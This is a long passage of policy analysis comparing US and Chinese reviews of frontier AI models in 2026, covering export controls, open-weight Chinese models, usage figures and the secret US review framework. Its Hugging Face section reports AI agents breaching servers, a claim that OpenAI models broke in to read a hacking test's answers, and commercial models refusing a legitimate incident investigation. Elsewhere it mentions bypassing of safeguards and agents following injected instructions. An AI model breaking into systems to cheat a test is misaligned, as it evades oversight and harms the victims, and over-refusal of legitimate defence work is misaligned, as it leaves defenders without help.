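Thorbecke thinks self-interest makes this concern believable. A party that insists on controlling society has little reason to tolerate machines it cannot control, even if its officials publicly dismiss talk of extinction as American fearmongering. This argument is reasonable for AI that acts on its own, but less reassuring for hacking tools that obey their users, because the Chinese state may want those for itself.

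### The two reviews side by side

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory before a public launch |
| Coverage | The most capable closed models | Public services that could influence opinion |
| Who decides | The director of the NSA | The CAC, first in the province and then nationally |
| Main tests | Hacking ability | Banned content, training data and refusals |
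| If a model does badly | No procedure in the order | The service cannot lawfully launch |
| Open weights | Exempt | No filing needed unless the company offers a public service |
| What is public | The order, but not the framework or benchmark | The rules, test standard and list of approved services |

The two review systems hardly overlap. A model that writes excellent attack code could alarm the NSA and still pass the Chinese review if it gives approved answers about Taiwan. A model that talks freely about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre would fail in China, but it would probably never come to the NSA's attention if it were harmless to computer networks.

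Both sides of the American debate can therefore misuse the comparison with China. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, so it is wrong to say that China does not restrain its AI companies. Models do face stricter review under Chinese law than under American law, as the other side says, but the strictness mostly applies to other dangers.

### The October 2026 export controls

China moved closer to regulating dangerous abilities through its export rules. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of exports that are banned or require a licence. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) notice included 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. Meanwhile, companies had to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it to foreigners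 or coming under foreign control.

The ministries would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and change its form, which can help it avoid detection. They would also restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. Xinhua's Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that a ministry spokesperson said such tools could be used against critical infrastructure and could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained them.

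The draft also includes numerical limits, which Rong (2026) explained in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*. A large model's core technology becomes restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

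The ranking condition may prove the most important, because it can catch strong models that fall below the other limits. Rong's example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is below the size limit at 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. But a model can also drop out of the top ten without becoming less dangerous.

Some agents would also need a licence. One condition is that an agent can break a job into at least 20 linked steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. Another is that at least 60 agents can work together efficiently.

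#### What the exemptions leave out

The exemptions are wide and cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore exempt despite its ranking, and so are the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which both have more than two trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above that limit, but it is closed, so it does not get this exemption.

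Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A company would need a licence to install such a model on a customer's servers abroad, but would get one automatically if it ran the model on its own overseas cloud. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 at all.

According to Xie and Huang, a company that wants to open-source a restricted technology would get an automatic licence, which officials described as close to approval on filing. The government would then learn of a powerful open model before its release, which the American framework does not provide for. An account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going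 global* (2026).

An automatic licence is only a notice, and the draft doesn't require officials to test the model during that time. But a government that wanted to stop a dangerous release could build on the licensing process.

#### Why China acted

The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, but the Manus case suggests it was not purely routine. Manus, which had developed its AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. Rong sees the case as an important cause of the new controls, which would make it harder for a company to develop technology in China and then sell it through a foreign office.

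In early July 2026, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models. Concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the officials' wish to protect Chinese technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

After an American company announced Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, China considered keeping more of its own technology at home. This is roughly what critics of racing would predict, but the Manus deal would probably have led to tighter controls even without Mythos.

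### How Chinese officials and commentators see American policy

Chinese officials treat the strongest American models as a security threat. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. American officials say almost the same about Kimi. Chen wrote about the models, not the NSA's early access to them, so his article only partly supports the idea that the American review alarms Beijing.

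Beijing resents export controls more openly. In its 2026 framework, TC260 lists them among the risks to AI's supply chain and accuses "individual countries" of maliciously blocking it. The commerce ministry also opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies in October, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Some Chinese commentators doubt that Washington's security concerns are sincere. In September a Chinese journal translated Remler's CNAS study, which recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The editors' introduction, which Huxiu republished in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), describes the security threats in the study as material for lobbying the US government to suppress China. It adds that Chinese models threaten America's monopoly over digital infrastructure,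 which it says America has used as a weapon.

The suspicion has some basis, since American officials openly want dominance as well as security, but it does not make the American and British test results for Kimi K3 wrong. Chinese officials also use security rules to gain leverage. Rong describes the October draft partly as a way for China to gain bargaining chips in AI negotiations, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's description of the draft as routine housekeeping.

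Chinese experts have paid more attention to chip restrictions and China's own filing rules than to American model testing, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Many feel China already has a fairly complete system of AI governance while the United States lacks even a basic federal one, and they ask why Washington presents itself as the leader on safety. Others say that if the United States is truly worried about frontier AI, it should first strengthen its rules at home.

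The US framework is voluntary and unpublished, which makes it a weak basis for lecturing other countries. But an American official could reply that China's filing system, though legally binding, would approve a model with Mythos's hacking ability if the model gave politically acceptable answers.

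## Open Chinese models and the contest for users abroad

Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including hospitals abroad and criminals in the United States. Critics therefore ask what the American government gains by examining American models when a comparable Chinese one may be free to everyone a few months later.

### Why the framework cannot reach Chinese models

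The American framework works only with companies that want to take part. Someone familiar with the discussions told Axios that developers cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", and added, "China doesn't care about that." A Beijing company also has good reason not to give the NSA an unreleased model.

Officials cannot use the framework after a release either, because it explicitly places no restrictions on open models that are already out. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy called it a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said the government was still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", which was probably not what the administration wanted.

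A stricter framework would face the same technical problem. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban accounts or repair failed safeguards, as AISI warned in July 2026. American testers found GLM-5.2 harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, noted that people who run such a model themselves can still bypass its safeguards.

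### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Within a day the model had replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see). No Chinese model had topped the ranking before, according to The Wire China (2026). President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai the next day to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

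CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Moonshot's K3 on 23 July, four days before the model's weights came out. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Neither government had any power over the release, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

Few people can run K3 at home. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about the combined memory of a hundred laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Chris McGuire told CFR that the model needs specialised cloud chips, and that American firms make almost all of them. Most users therefore depend on a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. Seven hosts offered K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter as soon as the weights were released, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per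 million tokens read and $15 per million written.

Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* pointed out that customers might never see the terms. The licence gives Moonshot some control over large cloud companies, but in practice none over a criminal who rents a few servers.

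McGuire noted that K3 costs more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models, although Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* described its price as dramatically lower than those of comparable models. Both can be right, because American companies also sell smaller, cheaper versions. Other Chinese models cost far less. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated company attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

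### Hugging Face and the models that refused

The week K3 appeared, a Chinese open model helped the American company Hugging Face deal with a cyberattack. Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing AI models and data. An intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, then stole passwords and keys, and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the security team used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events.

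Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with leading commercial models over the internet. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that the company said would usually take days. This also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

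Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. It also reports that the attackers, which Hugging Face could not identify at first, were OpenAI models that had broken in to read the answers to a hacking test they were taking.

David Sacks used the case to argue against restrictions, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to Fortune (2026). But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

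Hugging Face has the stronger argument. The companies' own safeguards blocked its requests, and no government review was holding the models back. But review can make such refusals more common. The administration restricted Fable 5 in June after reports that users could get around its safeguards on hacking, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to make them stricter. Developers could reduce the problem by checking the identity of security teams in advance and relaxing the refusals for them. Some teams would still prefer a model they can run privately, and the best model of that kind in July was Chinese.

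### How much people use Chinese models

Most published figures on the use of Chinese models come from OpenRouter, where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. Chinese models processed about 60% of the tokens American companies used there in July 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Another estimate put the share at 63% in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. CNBC's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, are lower, with a share above 30% every week since 8 February and a peak of 46%.

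The latest worldwide count covers the week ending 22 November, when Chinese models handled about 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Two DeepSeek models were the most used, ahead of the more famous K3. There appear to be no comparable figures for individual countries.

By Sriram Krishnan's preferred measure, a count of tokens, China is winning on OpenRouter, but the measure has serious problems:

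- Tokens are not people or finished jobs. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that AI agents sent 79% of its tokens by November, and that agents may reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times.
- Tokens are not money. Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but took roughly half of all spending, according to an analysis in Fortune (2026). Its customers were therefore paying about seven times as much per token as everyone else on average.
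- OpenRouter is one marketplace. It misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. It also misses people who download a model and run it themselves, which has the opposite effect.

American developers are also losing share in a market that is growing extremely fast. The 99 trillion tokens that went to models from outside China in that November week were about 18 times OpenRouter's total for a week a year earlier. The figures show that Chinese models have become normal tools for cost-conscious developers, many of them American, but they are much weaker evidence that the world is abandoning American AI.

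### Did the June suspension drive customers away?

Five Democratic senators predicted in August that, after the suspension of Fable 5, customers abroad "will plan around that uncertainty". They expected some to delay projects, keep American models out of important systems or adopt Chinese ones as a precaution (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

There is little evidence so far that the prediction came true, though it is reasonable. The senators named no foreign company that had switched, and there appears to be no published account of a foreign company or allied government changing supplier because of the suspension. Some may have done so quietly, since companies rarely announce such decisions.

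The known switches to Chinese models were made to save money. The American startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive said saved millions. DoorDash, the American delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use cheaper Chinese models for routine analysis. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that the main attractions were cost and the freedom to adapt a model, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made things worse.

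The dates support him. Yicai's November figures showed Chinese models leading OpenRouter for the thirtieth week in a row, so the models took the lead in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the suspension. If their share rose further that summer, it would be hard to say how much the suspension contributed, because GLM-5.2 came out in June and K3 in July.

Allied governments said little in public. Britain tested K3 jointly with the United States about three weeks after Fable 5 returned, so the suspension evidently did not end cooperation between the two countries' testers.

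The suspension still conflicted with another American policy. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created a programme to export American AI as "full-stack" packages. The aim is for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and ways of governing AI, according to the text in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). A foreign ministry that buys such a package has to trust that the package will keep working. After June it had reason to ask for backup arrangements or a model it could run on its own computers.

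China is competing for the same customers. At the Shanghai conference, Xi presented WAICO, a new international AI body with 29 founding signatories and a programme of infrastructure and training for developing countries. No major Western democracy joined, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

Chinese suppliers can be unreliable too. Bresnick warned that a company building its software around Chinese models could "wake up one day" to find that Beijing had stopped the updates. The company would still have the weights it had already downloaded, whereas Fable 5's customers lost the whole model. Customers like open weights because nobody can take them back, and security officials fear them for the same reason.

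### Other ways to deal with Chinese models

Chinese open models may harm their users by leaking data, spreading propaganda or following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. They may also help attackers harm other people. Most of the tools available to the US government address the danger to users and do little about attackers.

| Tool | What it could achieve | What it could not stop |
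|---|---|---|
| Published assessments | Warn buyers and defenders | Anyone who ignores the warning |
| Procurement ban | Keep a model off government systems | Use by companies, the public and criminals |
| Entity List | Deny the developer American technology | Use of weights already published |
| Liability for hosts | Make American hosts test a model or drop it | Foreign hosts and private copies |
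| Ban on hosting | Remove a model from American cloud services | Foreign hosts and private copies |
| American open-weight models | Win users who want a model they control | Attackers, who would have another model to choose from |

#### Published assessments

Publishing test results is the easiest of these to defend because it restricts nobody. When Remler proposed his 72-hour deadline in June 2026, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late.

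CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the department held the results for months while its leaders hesitated, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author was then at the State Department. The process has since improved, and the assessment of K3 took seven days.

Seventy-two hours may be too short for thorough testing. A single attempt at Zero Energy can take a model almost two days, and the testers then have to work out what happened. A quick preliminary result followed by a fuller one would be more realistic. This would be most useful before the weights come out, which is possible if the developer announces the model early enough, as Moonshot did.

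Assessments can also find faults that ordinary buyers would miss. According to Remler, CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions. A bank could use that result when choosing a model. It would not change which model a criminal chooses, though, and a published score might even help criminals find the best model for hacking.

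#### Procurement bans

The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and to remove any they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department dated the order 24 July but did not publish it until 20 October, so other buyers could not learn from it for almost three months.

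China's commerce ministry called the ban an abuse of national security. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, said in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) that Washington can keep the models out of federal agencies but cannot contain their wider use. Contractors may extend the ban's effect somewhat if they find it simpler to drop DeepSeek everywhere than to keep separate systems for government work. However, the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, not the companies behind K3 and GLM-5.2.

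#### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to the organisations on it. Officials considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, is already on the list. The listing did not stop Zhipu from building the best open model of June 2026 or Hugging Face from running it a few weeks later, because the list mainly limits what a company can receive from America.

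A listing can still make the next model harder to build by cutting a developer off from American chips and software. This works slowly, and it works less well if the developer can rent chips in another country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation in July. These would have a similar purpose and would also not affect weights people have already downloaded.

#### Rules for hosts

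K3's size gives the government a better opportunity to regulate its use. A model that needs a rack of expensive chips usually reaches customers through a hosting company, and hosts in the United States must obey American law. According to Axios, the administration considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

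Hosts currently do little checking. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before offering it, but it now warns in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", according to Just Security. Liability would give hosts a strong reason to test models, but it might also make them drop Chinese ones, since no host can honestly guarantee that a model with trillions of parameters has no hidden flaws.

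Commerce could also prohibit hosting outright, using its powers over foreign information technology. It used them in 2024 against one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in 2025 against a category of products, Chinese connected cars. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends publishing test results first, so that a ban would look less arbitrary to allies and have a better chance of surviving in court.

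*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes opening the American market to any model, foreign or domestic, that passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is fairer than singling out China, and it would close the gap between closed American models and open Chinese ones. But it would make a voluntary review compulsory, and people who already had the weights could still use them.

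All these rules would push some users towards foreign hosts or private copies. The administration was reportedly considering a ban after K3's launch. Uko (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. A ban that covered private use would also have left Hugging Face without the model it relied on in July.

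Companies are divided over restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among 25 companies that signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on them. Anthropic did not sign, but Dario Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban on such models. These positions do not quite match Sacks's accusation that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

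#### American open-weight models

Bresnick wants the United States to compete with Chinese developers on openness and price. This would suit the export programme, because foreign governments could run an open American model on their own computers, where Washington could not switch it off. Such a model would also have given Hugging Face an alternative to GLM-5.2. Users would avoid the Communist Party talking points and, perhaps, some of the security flaws in Chinese models.

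Competing for users abroad with strong American open models would not make attackers weaker. A strong American open model is as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one, and criminals would get one sooner if American developers published models close to their best. Because the framework exempts open models, competing this way makes the gap in the review more serious.

### When reviewing American models still helps

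None of these tools can keep a dangerous ability secret for long once Chinese developers can reproduce it. The review of American models can give defenders time, roughly the four to seven months by which AISI estimates open models lag in hacking.

The order lets the government use up some of that time. Suppose a comparable open model appears 150 days after an American developer finishes its own. If trusted partners get the American model immediately, they have 150 days to find and repair weaknesses. If the NSA has the model alone for the first 30 days, they have 120, a fifth less. The government can make up for this by passing on the weaknesses as soon as it finds them, but if its review ends with a classified report and no repairs, defenders are worse off than with no review.

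Review could also prevent attacks by getting weak safeguards in closed models fixed before release. In July K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking, so a criminal whom Anthropic or OpenAI refused had no equally good open model to turn to. Sacks's rule that America should not stop its own models from doing what Chinese models already do is sensible, but in July it did not apply to the most dangerous things American models could do.

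By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was free to download, so restricting American models at the level of Claude Mythos 5 mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules. A sensible threshold for review would therefore rise as open models improve, so that examiners spend their time on abilities that no downloadable model has yet.

Review would stay useful for longer if Beijing limited open releases. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed a model as capable as K3 to be released with open weights. In July, leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society visitors that they felt no government pressure to close their models, though the visitors suspected that this might change.

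## The dispute over secret and unwritten rules

Early access to a dangerous model helps defenders only if officials act on what they learn, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they do. The administration has classified its tests and has not published the framework for using them. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studies the competition with China, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The administration's supporters can reply that a country in a race should not show its rival how it judges its own models. That is a good reason to hide the tests, but it justifies withholding the framework much less well.

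### The case for secrecy

Publishing the benchmark would help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Even critics mostly accept this. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) agrees that some technical detail should stay classified and that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle.

Officials can also act faster without fixed rules. The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic launched it, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. An ordinary regulation often takes a year or more, because the agency has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer them. Open models lag American ones in hacking by four to seven months, so the danger might have spread before the government finished its rules. The need for speed is a better reason for improvising in June than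 for keeping the rules secret in December.

The framework is a different kind of document from the benchmark. Officials may classify information only if they expect its release to damage national security, and an official's remarks to Axios implied that the framework was unclassified. People briefed on it described much of it to reporters within days, so Chinese intelligence presumably knows what they disclosed. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not even disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, though a start date seems unlikely to help a Chinese laboratory.

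### How a voluntary request becomes hard to refuse

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the administration had created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". In his view, the administration now decides what standards the best models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them. A June post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

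Conner accepts that no single step created a licence. The pressure built up over about four weeks:

1. On 12 June the government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market, which showed every developer that it could.
2. It did not publish what Anthropic should have done differently. The Foundation for American Innovation's post claimed that even the administration did not seem to know which safeguards would satisfy it.
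3. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI gave up its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 and began with a limited preview at officials' request.
4. Twelve days later the administration cleared the model for general release, so OpenAI's launch date had come to depend on official approval.

De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. A rough version of that calculation shows that the government needs little pressure. Suppose a company loses 12 days by complying and risks a 19-day suspension by refusing. If every lost day does the same harm, the company should comply when it puts the risk of suspension above 12/19, or 63%. But a day of suspension probably does more harm, because customers lose a product they already use. If it does three times as much, the company should comply at any risk above 12/57, or 21%. With a threshold that low, officials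 would not have to threaten anyone after one well-known suspension.

The timing fits this account but doesn't prove it. OpenAI described its preview as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, and it had an agreement with CAISI before June. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but it also already had such an agreement. These companies would have shared some models anyway. The change to GPT-5.6's launch is the best evidence of pressure because OpenAI said publicly that it had wanted a different launch.

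The word "licensing" is also slightly misleading. Releasing a product without a compulsory licence is illegal, but a company that ignores the framework breaks no law. However, a licence applicant normally knows what to submit, who will decide and how to appeal, and American developers have faced delays without most of those protections. All the known delays came before the framework existed, so the August rules may have made the process more predictable for companies that have seen them.

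### What the law allows

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* makes the main legal argument against the licensing charge, that courts would block any compulsory permit system that lacks a plausible basis in statute. The Supreme Court has also required clear authority from Congress before agencies decide questions of great economic importance.

This prediction is compatible with Conner's charge, because he is describing how companies behave rather than what a court would enforce. Judges can strike down a permit system only if someone sues, and a company that has agreed to a request has little to challenge. OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by suing over a 12-day preview.

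The June export controls had a firmer legal basis because Congress has given the executive branch power over exports. Anthropic might have argued that the department had exceeded its power over foreigners by taking a model away from Americans too. But an ordinary lawsuit would probably have lasted much longer than the 19-day suspension, so even a company with a good case had reason to negotiate.

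Just Security's article presents willing cooperation as a greater concern than compulsion. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners, so a developer and the government could restrict it to them indefinitely. Large companies might like an arrangement that gives them official approval and keeps competitors out. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own proposals for governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. OpenAI may sincerely want these for safety, but they could also benefit the company because it can easily afford them.

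### Who has read the rules

More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework and arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers when previewing the document.

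Forlini's sources described the August meeting slightly differently, saying that "a variety of smaller companies" attended alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts can be true if officials invited a few small companies and left out most. Nvidia and Meta have published open models, so open developers had some representation, but not from companies whose whole business depends on openness.

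The secrecy matters little to most small developers. The framework reportedly covers only the most advanced closed models, so the companies that have read it are mostly the ones that have to deal with it. But secrecy puts a company approaching the frontier at a disadvantage, because it can't tell whether its next model will be covered or plan the launch accordingly. It also matters to open developers, because the administration was considering ending their exemption within days of the meeting.

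The choice of trusted partners may affect competition more. By early August about 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them, according to De Mooy. A security company on the list could use a model to find flaws for its clients months before a competitor could buy access to the same model. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of selection. The advice is sensible, but a community bank is less able to follow it than a national one.

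### Favouritism and retaliation

Conner gives examples of how a president could abuse this discretion. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. It could delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It could also demand politically acceptable answers as a condition of release, which would probably be unconstitutional but hard to discover.

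These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has published evidence that any of them happened. Conner takes them seriously because of how the government has treated Anthropic. Since February 2026 the Pentagon has been fighting the company in court over an attempt to designate it a "supply chain risk". The export controls followed in June. Conner concedes that those controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too.

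The government's different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June could have an innocent explanation. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials became concerned about a way round its safeguards, whereas OpenAI consulted them before launch. Anthropic also commented on the draft framework and attended the August meeting, so the government had not shut it out. But officials have published no reasons for either decision that outsiders could compare, so neither critics nor officials can show whether the government retaliated against Anthropic or treated it fairly.

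### Whether uncertainty slows releases

Before the framework was finished, companies were unsure for weeks about the review process, including which models it covered and whether it was really voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

Unpredictable review times can delay a launch even if the average review is short. Suppose officials finish half of their reviews in 10 days and half in 50. The average is 30 days, but a company that has promised its customers a launch date must plan for 50. That is 20 days longer than a fixed 30-day review, or more than a fifth of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December. Anyone worried about America's lead should therefore want a published time limit.

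There is little evidence of a general slowdown, though. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and OpenAI had launched both Astra models by the end of November. Those launches might have come sooner under clear rules, but no company has said so publicly. The uncertainty may harm customers more than the AI companies. De Mooy points out that universities, hospitals and banks learned in June that the government could switch off an important supplier without warning or published conditions for switching it back on.

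### What could be public

For decades the American government has published technical limits for export controls, such as encryption key length and chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes the same division for AI and asks five questions that any review should be able to answer. The last column gives examples of what the government could still keep secret.

| Question | What the government could publish | What it could keep secret |
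|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The kinds of ability that matter and the standard of proof | The test tasks and exact passing scores |
| How long can a review last? | The maximum length and what happens when it ends | Technical findings that explain a delay |
| Who gets early access? | The criteria for choosing partners | The weaknesses of a partner's systems |
| How can a developer object? | The appeal procedure | Intelligence about particular threats |
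| What will the public learn? | Yearly numbers of reviews, their length and their results | Flaws that nobody has repaired |

De Mooy's most important proposal is that a developer may release its model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This would stop officials from quietly extending a 30-day review to 60 days. It could also allow the release of a model that nobody has tested properly, because an agency that had to pause its tests, as Britain's AISI did in August, might miss the deadline. She allows for this by letting officials order a limited delay while they collect more evidence.

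A public threshold is harder to design. She suggests using the computing power used to train a model as a first screen, because developers know it before training begins. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, since better methods and later training can make a model much more capable without taking it over the limit. A company whose model exceeded the limit would know to expect a review, but the result would still depend on the classified tests.

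She also says that days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. But CAISI published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction either did not cover Chinese models or did not last.

The NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Publishing the rules alone would not solve this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who can work on classified projects. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

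This would keep the tests secret while letting other experts check them. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the government, and several already work for the agencies they would be checking. They would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The same proposal would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does, an easy improvement that would reveal nothing about the tests.

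### The bills before Congress

The administration could adopt most of these reforms itself, but only a law would bind both it and later administrations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted to make CAISI permanent and have it certify private auditors for the large developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). More than 200 state legislators objected that it would override state laws.

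In July, Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor to judge whether their safety practices were good enough. They would then have to publish the report and explain anything they removed from it. Smaller frontier developers would have lighter duties.

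The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the homeland security secretary a similar power.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the power applies | An imminent risk of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | After a serious incident, such as 10 deaths or a loss of control |
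| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days at a time | None |
| Notice to Congress | Within three days | A report, with no deadline |
| Publication | Final orders, with redactions | Not required |
| Courts | Mostly only after a final order | A petition within 60 days |

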